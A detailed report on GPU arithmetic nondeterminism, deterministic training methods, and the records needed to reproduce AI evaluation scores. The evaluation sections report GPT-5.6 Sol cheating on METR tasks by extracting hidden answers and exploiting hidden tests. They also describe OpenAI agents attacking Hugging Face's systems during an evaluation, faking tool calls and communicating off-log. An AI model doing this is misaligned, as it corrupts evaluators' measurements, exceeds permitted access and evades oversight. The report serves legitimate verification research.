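Some GPU programs, called kernels, add numbers in a different order each time they run. This happens in the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates the gradient (how to change each parameter to reduce the loss). For attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, hundreds of processors on the GPU each calculate a share of the same total. The fastest method is for each processor to add its share as soon as it finishes, using an atomic addition, which prevents processors from overwriting each other's work but doesn't fix the order. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran identical backward passes ten times with atomic additions. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when tokens could attend only to earlier ones. With a fixed order, both deviations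 were zero.

The order can also change when engineers divide the work among a different number of chips. Many models are too large for one GPU, so several GPUs each hold a slice of a layer and add up their partial results. One GPU might add eight products from left to right:

((((((*p*₁ + *p*₂) + *p*₃) + *p*₄) + *p*₅) + *p*₆) + *p*₇) + *p*₈

Two GPUs would each add four products, then combine the totals:

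(((*p*₁ + *p*₂) + *p*₃) + *p*₄) + (((*p*₅ + *p*₆) + *p*₇) + *p*₈)

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model answered competition mathematics problems under 12 setups, which combined four numbers of GPUs with three batch sizes. With the same random seed, it produced 12 different answers to every problem. Changing only the number of GPUs moved its accuracy by more than 4%, which is little more than one problem on this 30-problem test.

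Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect each answer. If the batch is small, a kernel may split one long sum among several processors to keep them all busy. With a large batch, each processor can have a whole sum to itself. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the service. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason chatbots give inconsistent answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company notes that language models usually generate text without atomic additions, so chance ordering can't explain the inconsistency. Training runs normally fix their batch sizes in advance, so varying batch sizes mostly affect evaluation and reinforcement learning, both of which generate text.

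Results can also vary between chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU, using Nvidia's own library. None gave bit-identical results on all three. Where two chips gave different results, 88–99% of the output values differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. The library uses different kernels on different chips, and the matrix-multiplication circuits round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that Nvidia doesn't document.

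Some programs choose a kernel by timing several on the machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues tried this for nine typical multiplications on three kinds of GPU. The same option was fastest on every kind of GPU for only three of the multiplications. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the choice for one multiplication changed, because two options were almost equally fast. An engineer who doesn't record these choices could get different results on the same machine.

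Software updates can also change the arithmetic. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the driver sometimes produces a kernel's final machine code when the program loads. A new driver can therefore change the results of an unchanged program. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode, but that mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

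Unexplained differences can also come from changed inputs rather than rounding. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This raised the apparent disagreement between GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points in tests that otherwise agreed perfectly.

### How small differences grow

A difference of less than a millionth between two runs can make a parameter visibly different after one step. Many training programs calculate each update in 32-bit precision and then round the parameter to bfloat16. If the updates differ slightly, the parameter will nearly always round to the same value in both runs. But if the unrounded result is close to the midpoint between two adjacent bfloat16 values, it may round up in one run and down in the other, and the parameter will then differ by 0.4–0.8%. The next step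 uses the changed parameter to calculate the gradient, so the difference spreads to other parameters.

Generated text can diverge faster, because a small numerical difference can change which token is chosen. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 30.1% and 30.0%, a slight change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterward may be different. Yang and colleagues cite a test of a 7-billion-parameter model in which changing the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Some answers differed in length by thousands of tokens.

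Two models that have diverged may still be equally good on average, but Yang and colleagues note that retrained models can fail on individual examples that earlier versions got right. This is a problem for an investigator who wants to know why a model gave a particular dangerous answer, because a rebuilt copy might not give it.

Lower precision makes the divergence worse. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model on two GPUs with the same model on four, before any training. Going from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many predicted tokens with 4-bit numbers as with bfloat16. Developers are adopting these smaller formats to save money, so exact comparisons are likely to become harder without countermeasures.

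### Two engines, one model

Reinforcement learning commonly uses two programs with the same parameters. A generation engine writes answers as fast as possible, and a training engine calculates how to update the model. Each is tuned for its own job, so the two often use different kernels and numbers of GPUs. A basic version of the update is

*θ* ← *θ* + *μ* · E[*R*(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*, *θ*)]

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *μ* sets the size of the update, *R*(*a*) is the reward for an answer *a*, and π(*a*, *θ*) is the probability that the model gives that answer. E means an average over answers the model generates. The formula assumes that the answers were generated by the same model that is being updated.

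When separate engines generate the answers and train the model, they can give the same token different probabilities. If the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the training engine gives it 0.27, the answers come from a slightly different model than the one whose probabilities appear in the update. Small errors can build up over many updates, and Zhang and colleagues warn that training can collapse. They consider the problem much more severe in mixture-of-experts models, where a small change can send a token to a different part of the network.

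To test this, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. With ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, it eventually solved 60% of the problems on its first attempt. Making the results independent of batch size raised this to 68%, and making the two engines agree exactly raised it to 73%. These results come from one small model and one dataset, and random variation between training runs could account for part of the improvement.

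Some less demanding fixes don't require exact agreement. Developers can switch from bfloat16 to another 16-bit format that is more precise but covers a smaller range of numbers. They can also weight each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities and cap the weights so that a few extreme cases don't dominate. These methods may be enough for good training, but a verifier still couldn't reproduce the run exactly.

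### Fixing the order

Fixing the order slows training least when the setup never changes. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% slowdown for Megatron Core, Nvidia's software for training large models. Megatron Core guarantees the same results only for repeated runs of the same configuration, so changing the number of GPUs can still change them.

Attention is harder to make deterministic. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode in which processors add their partial results in a fixed order. Processors that finish early must wait their turn, which can cut the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%, according to Qiang and colleagues.

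The DASH system reduces the waiting by changing the order in which processors do their work. With four processors and four totals, for example, the first processor contributes to totals 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, the second to 2, 3, 4 and 1, and so on. No two processors need the same total at once, and each total still receives its shares in a fixed order. When tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, the processors have unequal amounts of work, so DASH also pairs long tasks with short ones.

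With DASH, the backward pass ran up to 1.28 times as fast as in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. Even if the largest slowdown and the largest gain occurred in the same setting, throughput would still be only about 79% of the nondeterministic level. For complete transformer blocks (the repeating units of a language model), the average gain was about 5%. In one case with very long sequences, DASH was slightly slower than the original deterministic mode because signaling between processors took too long.

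Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels keep batch size from affecting the results. They do the additions for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch, for instance by having one processor always handle a whole sum. Yang and colleagues report that the kernels reduce matrix-multiplication throughput by about 20%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, builds on these kernels. Using SGLang's version, Zhang and colleagues measured 10–33% more latency for a complete model.

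These kernels don't help if the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore add numbers in a fixed binary tree. For eight products, the tree is

((*p*₁ + *p*₂) + (*p*₃ + *p*₄)) + ((*p*₅ + *p*₆) + (*p*₇ + *p*₈))

One GPU can calculate the whole tree. Two GPUs can calculate half each and then add their results, and four can take one pair each. The additions are grouped the same way in each case, so the result is identical bit for bit. In the test with 12 setups, batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average number of different answers from 12 to 7.87, and using the tree as well reduced it to one. Together the two methods increased latency by 22–63%.

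DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, appears to have made a large training system deterministic with much less overhead. Yang and colleagues describe the system behind its V4 models as deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end. It replaces Nvidia's matrix library, which chooses kernels according to batch size, with DeepSeek's own. In the backward pass, each processor writes its results to a separate area of memory, and the system adds them in a fixed order. jianyuh (2026) adds in *DeepSeek V4 Infra* that the compiler turns off shortcuts that would change the rounding. DeepSeek's matrix multiplication reportedly matches or beats the usual split method in most major cases.

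*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an attention method that scores compressed blocks of earlier text and reads only the highest-scoring ones. The method calculates part of these scores with 4-bit numbers. If two blocks have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference could change which one the model reads.

The evidence for DeepSeek's determinism comes from descriptions of its system, and outsiders can't test it by repeating the training. Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek's models as open-weight, meaning that the developers publish the weights but only partly disclose the data and methods.

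### Open-1B: the same bits on a cluster and a laptop

Gensyn, the company where Donaghy and colleagues work, trained Open-1B so that outsiders could replay its training steps exactly on other hardware. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a digest for every step.

Its software library, RepOps, is meant to produce identical bits on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips. Engineers had to remove several differences between them:

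- RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip, even where another order would be faster.
- Some chips can multiply and add with a single rounding, the operation that upset one of the climate models. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while the other chips normally keep them. RepOps makes every chip discard them.
- Each chip maker has its own random-number generator. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so any chip can produce it.
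- Processors and Nvidia GPUs can round division differently. To calculate averages, the training program multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal instead.

Most of the model's matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers. Integer sums are exact as long as they don't overflow, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Gensyn chose integers for speed, because its reproducible bfloat16 kernels were about 1.6 times slower.

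The order of the data also had to stay the same on any number of GPUs, so Open-1B uses the seed and the list of data files to define one numbered sequence of passages. With *R* GPUs, GPU number *r* takes passage *m* whenever *m* mod *R* = *r*. Adding GPUs changes which GPU reads a passage but not the training step that uses it.

To audit a step, an outsider repeats the cluster's work on one device:

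1. The auditor loads the model's parameters, the optimizer's state and the position in the data just before the step.
2. The audit program recreates the batch. For most of the run this is 1,152 passages, which the cluster's 48 GPUs processed in 288 groups of four.
3. The program processes these groups one at a time. It first adds the gradients from each GPU's groups, then the totals of the eight GPUs in each machine.
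4. It combines the six machines' totals in the same pattern as the cluster: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. It then joins the first two pairs and adds the last.
5. The program updates the parameters, and the auditor compares the digest of the result with the published one.

The program keeps only a few partial totals at a time, so the device doesn't need the memory of a whole cluster, but a replay may be slow. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long a replay takes, though their speed measurements imply about 15 minutes per step on one H100, the kind of GPU in the cluster. A laptop would need much longer. Most steps also fall between two saved checkpoints, so the auditor would have to start from the earlier one. Checking the last step before a new checkpoint would require replaying 100 steps, which would take about a day on an H100. Alternatively, another auditor could supply the state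 just before that step, and the first auditor could check it against the published digest.

Replaying all 80,957 steps of the run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different parts. Donaghy and colleagues say that the run ends in a single hash that proves how they trained the model, but any step that auditors haven't checked could have used undeclared data.

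Training took 27.8 days of computing over 29.5 days. Ordinary PyTorch processed tokens 5.2 times as fast as RepOps on the same six machines, and 6.8 times as fast on a single machine. These figures leave out the digests, which took about six seconds per step. With the digests included, the six-machine ratio rises to about 6.7, so PyTorch could have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days.

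This slowdown probably also affected the model's quality. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size that trained on ten times as many tokens. Gensyn says limited resources and the slower software kept it from training Open-1B longer.

The evidence that the method works is good but incomplete. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each new segment repeated some steps from the previous one. Gensyn could check that training had resumed correctly by comparing the digests of these repeated steps. K2-Horizon's engineers, by contrast, got slightly different results when they resumed from the same checkpoint. But Donaghy and colleagues don't report any completed audits by outsiders or, as Rhyner and colleagues point out, any replay on a different number of devices. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors who can't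 inspect it would be relying on the developer's own software to check the developer.

A result can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong. In an earlier version of the run, an error in the 8-bit attention kernel set part of the gradient to zero, and training slowly became unstable. An auditor using the same software would have reproduced the error.

### Making addition exact

Even when numbers are added in a fixed order, chips from different makers can give different results if their matrix circuits round intermediate results differently. RepOps avoids those circuits for bfloat16, but this is slow. CertiSum instead looks for sums that need no rounding, because these give the same answer in any order.

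It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, which is a power of two. Counted in halves, these values are whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of two of them is at most 144. A 32-bit total can hold whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴. If every block had the same scale, a chip could therefore add more than 116,000 products without any rounding:

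2²⁴ ÷ 144 ≈ 116,508

In practice the scales vary, which makes some of the whole numbers larger. While converting data to 4 bits, CertiSum collects statistics that show whether a sum could exceed the limit. If it couldn't, CertiSum keeps the chip's fast result. Otherwise, it recalculates the sum exactly with a slower kernel. In tests on web text, 99.2% of the matrix results fit within 24 digits. CertiSum doesn't try the fast method for attention or for most calculations of parameter gradients, because its quick check rarely succeeds there.

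Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and got identical parameters and optimizer states. On the AMD chips, the results also stayed the same when the researchers divided the work differently. Each step took 11.8–60.5% longer with CertiSum than with ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. For the larger inputs, CertiSum was still faster than training in bfloat16.

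This adds far less overhead than Open-1B's method, but the test ran for only 200 steps, and CertiSum doesn't cover laptops. It also depends on 4-bit numbers, which have few enough digits to make exact sums practical. General methods for exact addition can make matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower.

### Exact agreement or a tolerance?

A verifier who can't reproduce a result bit for bit can accept one that is close enough. The table shows what each exact method protects against and its reported overhead, though the tests used different tasks and baselines.

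| Method | What can change without changing the bits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing but the time of the run | 2% |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size | About 20% of matrix-multiplication throughput |
| Zhang and colleagues' tree | Batch size and number of GPUs | 22–63% more latency |
| CertiSum | Chip maker (AMD or Nvidia) and division of work | 11.8–60.5% more time per step for larger inputs |
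| Open-1B | Type of chip and, by design, number of chips | 5.2–6.8 times the running time |

Exact comparison can detect very small changes. If a developer secretly replaced one of the 1,152 passages in an Open-1B batch, the batch's average gradient would change by only 1/1,152 of the difference between the two passages' gradients, or less than 0.1%. The digest would still change, but a verifier who tolerated differences of 0.1% could miss the substitution. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

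A tolerance works better for catching large deceptions, such as training on a different dataset or skipping half the steps. The developer can keep using its fastest kernels, but the verifier has to compare the numbers themselves, which for Open-1B means about 16 GB of parameters and optimizer state at each step. Differences also grow over a longer replay, so a tolerance that works for one step may be too strict for a hundred. Tolerances are also a problem when testing individual kernels, where Rhyner and colleagues say they could let many incorrect kernels pass.

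Exact checks can also fail for an honest developer, because a driver update or a different choice of kernel could change the digests. A mismatch doesn't show whether the error is tiny or huge, so it would make sense to compare digests first, then examine the numbers if the digests differ.

For frontier models, the extra computing time needed for exact checking depends mainly on whether the developer or the verifier has to use the slow arithmetic. Open-1B's method slows every step of training, even if auditors later check only a few. A developer could instead train with fast, deterministic kernels, and the verifier could reproduce their arithmetic afterward. Yang and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's closed matrix library orders its additions and wrote kernels that matched it bit for bit on recent Nvidia GPUs, except in cases affected by a bug they found in the library. Hawkeye imitates the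 arithmetic of Nvidia's matrix circuits on ordinary processors. Cooper and colleagues put the slowdown at about ten times, which might be acceptable for replaying a small sample of steps. The verifier would still need a record of the chips, software versions, kernel choices and division of work at each of those steps.

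## What records make an evaluation score checkable?

Repeating an evaluation usually costs far less than repeating a training run, so outsiders can realistically check a score, but they need to know how the first tester produced it. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80% of 500 tasks, and a second laboratory gets 74%. Without a record of the first run, nobody can tell whether the second laboratory used a different model, allowed less time or scored lower by chance.

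### The minimum record

| Item | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A company can replace the model behind a product name without changing the name |
| Date of access | It narrows down which version a hosted service was running |
| Prompts | Marin's 32B model looked far worse at math with one prompt format than with another |
| Sampling settings | They control how randomly the model picks its words and how much it reasons first |
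| Tools | A model that can run Python can test its own answers |
| Token and time budget | A model that runs out of tokens fails tasks it might have solved |
| Harness commit | The harness decides what the model can remember between steps and how a program reads its answers |
| Task-set version | Correcting a task can change the score of an unchanged model |
| Scoring code | Two programs can give the same answers different scores |
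| Number of attempts | A model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time |
| Excluded runs | Dropping crashed or suspicious runs can move the score in either direction |
| Full transcripts | They expose cheating, broken tools and wrongly marked answers |

Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes many of these details for FrontierMath, a test of several hundred very hard math problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the code and the exact versions of eight Python libraries that the model can use. Each problem has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 has to submit an answer in its next message. Each Python call can run for at most 30 seconds. Lowering the token limit to 100,000 would make the test harder, even if its name stayed the same.

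### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an AI agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 its developer, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

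| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that used different reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Across the six effort levels that ARC Prize tried, the Standard score varied by 45 points and the Provider Adapter score by only about three. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which may be noise or a real quirk of the model. Repeating those runs would help settle which, but each cost roughly $40,000–50,000.

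OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger gap.

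Both harnesses are valid. The Standard one compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use them. But a score quoted without its harness can mislead readers. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

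### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by their *time horizon*. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The fitted curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model has about an 82% chance on a one-hour task and 50% on a 12-hour one.

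In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed an exploit into an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. The same attempts gave three different results, depending on how METR treated the cheating:

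| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, so the upper limit of that interval is more than a year of nonstop work. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation.

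A checker who received only a record of which attempts passed would have counted the attempts that cheated as successes. To reproduce the 11.3-hour figure, the checker would also need the transcripts, METR's definition of cheating and a list of the attempts METR had marked down. The prompts matter too, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Corrections to the test and the formula

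A score can also change because the testers find errors in their own test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). On June 12, it released a version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together are the 42% that Epoch AI says had errors.

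In Tier 4, the hardest part, the update affected 19 of the original 50 problems. If the key had wrong answers for all 19, a solver who got every problem right would have scored only 62%. Some of the errors may have been less serious, but version 1 and version 2 scores still aren't comparable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that version 2 showed a significant increase in AI math capabilities. To tell how much of a score increase comes from better models rather than a better answer key, readers have to compare old and new models on the same version. Epoch AI keeps version 1 available.

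Until March 3, 2026, METR's formula mistakenly included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the point of 50% success toward longer tasks. METR (2026) reports that removing the effect of the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR didn't have to rerun any models, because the attempts and their pass marks hadn't changed.

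The choice of tasks can matter more than this error did. METR calculated a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with all 228 tasks, and 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 public ones. Nearly all the difference came from five public tasks on AI research, where Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

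METR numbers its task suites, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data. METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 in January, enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. The analysis code still included the penalty when version 1.1 came out, so to fully identify a result, a reader needs the date or the code commit as well as the version number.

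### Software that keeps the record

Most of the minimum record is tedious to write by hand, but a harness can save much of it automatically. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness defines each test in a configuration file with a version number. Its results file lists the scores, the test versions and the harness's own Git commit. It saves each question and answer only if the tester turns on an option.

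The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is built for longer tasks in which a model uses tools. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of tasks, a *solver* that runs the model on them, and a *scorer* that marks the results. Each run produces a log file with the settings, package versions, code commit, messages, tool calls and scores. If the scorer has a bug, someone can fix it and rescore the saved answers without running the model again. The log can contain only what reaches Inspect, so it won't show reasoning that a company hides or changes the company quietly makes to the model on its servers.

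A model's score can depend on the harness used, even on a multiple-choice test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on it with one harness and 48.8 with another, a gap that could easily reverse a ranking of models.

Every Eval Ever is also a shared format for results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched it in February 2026, according to its guide *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Converters translate logs from Inspect, EleutherAI's harness and HELM into the format, and contributors can also submit scores from papers and public leaderboards. By May, its database held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models, and the team had found 31 different reporting formats among them.

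A record in this format states who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and whether a higher score is better. For example, a line in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that an outside organization, Arcadia Impact, used Inspect version 0.3.87 to evaluate xAI's Grok 2 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The code for GAIA is in a separate package, so someone checking the score would also need that package's version.

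Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that they could include old and incomplete results. They mark unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a default. This makes the gaps visible, but it also lets a record pass the format's automatic checks without the settings needed to reproduce the result. The file with individual questions and answers is optional. OpenEval, another shared format, is organized around individual test items, so the answers are part of its basic structure.

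### Reruns at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a model's answers can still vary at this setting on ordinary servers because of small rounding differences, although evaluation suites and automated judges often depend on identical answers. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls random choices, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats numerical differences as a separate problem.

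Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much scores vary with hardware and batch size. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the setups when run with the usual bfloat16 arithmetic.

| Model | AIME'24 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
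|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the nine-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger test, the same model varied by about one point. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives rounding differences more chances to change the result.

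Repeated runs can also differ when the tester makes no deliberate changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in Yuan and colleagues' test fell to zero on AIME and to at most 0.23 points on MATH500. 32-bit arithmetic needs more memory and computing time, although their software saves memory by storing the parameters in 16 bits. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. They advise testers with enough computing power to do several runs at a temperature above zero instead, and to report the average score, the average answer length and error bars.

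A tester who saves the token probabilities might be able to estimate how unstable a score is without repeating the run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding noise mostly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and that the noise was similar in size across the four models tested. Fu and colleagues suggest this kind of estimate as a possibility, and they used only models small enough for one GPU.

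### When a rerun counts as a disagreement

If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

for 80% on 500 tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. It describes how well the model would probably do on other tasks of the same kind, if the 500 were a random sample of them.

Suppose a second laboratory tests the model on 500 different tasks of the same kind. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if it exceeds about five points. On a test with 30 problems, it would have to exceed 20 points.

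A rerun normally uses the same tasks, and then five points is often far too generous. Imagine that the model always solves 380 of the 500 tasks, never solves 80, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its average is still 80%, but only those 40 tasks can change between runs. The standard deviation of one run is

√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500 ≈ 0.63 points

and two honest runs would rarely differ by more than about 1.8 points. A rerun that scored 76% would be strong evidence that something had changed.

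Nobody can see this from the two totals, so the checker needs the result for each task. Suppose the first run solved 400 tasks and the second solved 380. On 35 tasks only the first run succeeded, and on 15 only the second did. If nothing had changed, those 50 tasks should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares the imbalance with what chance would produce:

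(35 − 15) / √(35 + 15) ≈ 2.8

A value above 1.96 counts as a disagreement at the 95% level. The scores differ by only four points, so the five-point rule would have missed the disagreement.

Rounding differences also change scores. In Yuan and colleagues' test on MATH500, the standard deviations of 0.83 to 1.59 points imply that two setups could differ by about 2.3 to 4.4 points before the gap exceeded the 95% threshold for chance variation. A checker who uses different chips should therefore run the model several times before blaming the developer. A developer who publishes 20 accurate scores should still expect about one to fail a check at that threshold by chance.

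None of these calculations accounts for a mistake that both runs share. For example, two laboratories that use the same incorrect answer key can agree on a wrong score.

### Models that change or disappear

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute their digest and test the same file years later. A tester using a hosted model has only its name. Some names identify a fixed version. The Grok 2 record, for instance, is for "grok-2-1212", which xAI named after its December 12 release date. A name without a date may later refer to a newer model. Even the same weights can give different results through another provider, so Every Eval Ever also records the service or software that ran the model.

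Testers can look for an unannounced change to a model by saving its answers to a fixed set of prompts on the day of the evaluation and sending the prompts again later. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that compares outputs this way to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. New chips or a different batch size can also change the answers, so a tester would have to measure the ordinary variation first. A provider that recognized the prompts could also send them to the old model.

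Once a company retires a hosted model, the logs are the only evidence left. An investigation that METR (2026) published in August shows that logs can be very useful but can also have many gaps. METR was trying to reconstruct a July attack on Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI agents in an evaluation. It couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. The entries, many of which were fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, and METR had to revise its report substantially after it received more.

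The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had been reset. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some communication took place on other services that the copy didn't cover.

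METR also estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. Testers should therefore send logs somewhere the agent can't reach and timestamp every action as it happens. Both are easy to do, but they have to be set up before the run.

### Transcripts and secret questions

Publishing every transcript would make scores much easier to check, but it would also reveal the test questions. Developers could then train on them, even by accident, as Marin did with the GSM8K test questions in its math data. Keeping the questions secret protects later scores from this, but it makes current scores harder to check.

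Testers often compromise by making part of the test public. Epoch AI has released 12 FrontierMath problems and recommends its logs for these as the best way to understand the test settings. METR has made 34 tasks public and asks people not to train on them. Outsiders can use such examples to check the prompts, the tools and the scoring, but the public part may be easier or harder than the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness, compared with its headline score of 7.8%.

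Testers could also publish a result for each secret task under a code number, such as "task 217: failed, 412,000 tokens", without the question or the answer. That would be enough for McNemar's test, and another laboratory with access to the same tasks could see which results differ from its own. These records wouldn't reveal whether an answer key was wrong or a model had cheated.

For those problems, someone eventually has to read the transcripts. A tester could publish a digest of the complete logs when it announces the score, then release the logs when it retires the questions. Readers could then check that nobody had edited the logs, but they might have to wait years, and the score may no longer matter by then. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could read them sooner.

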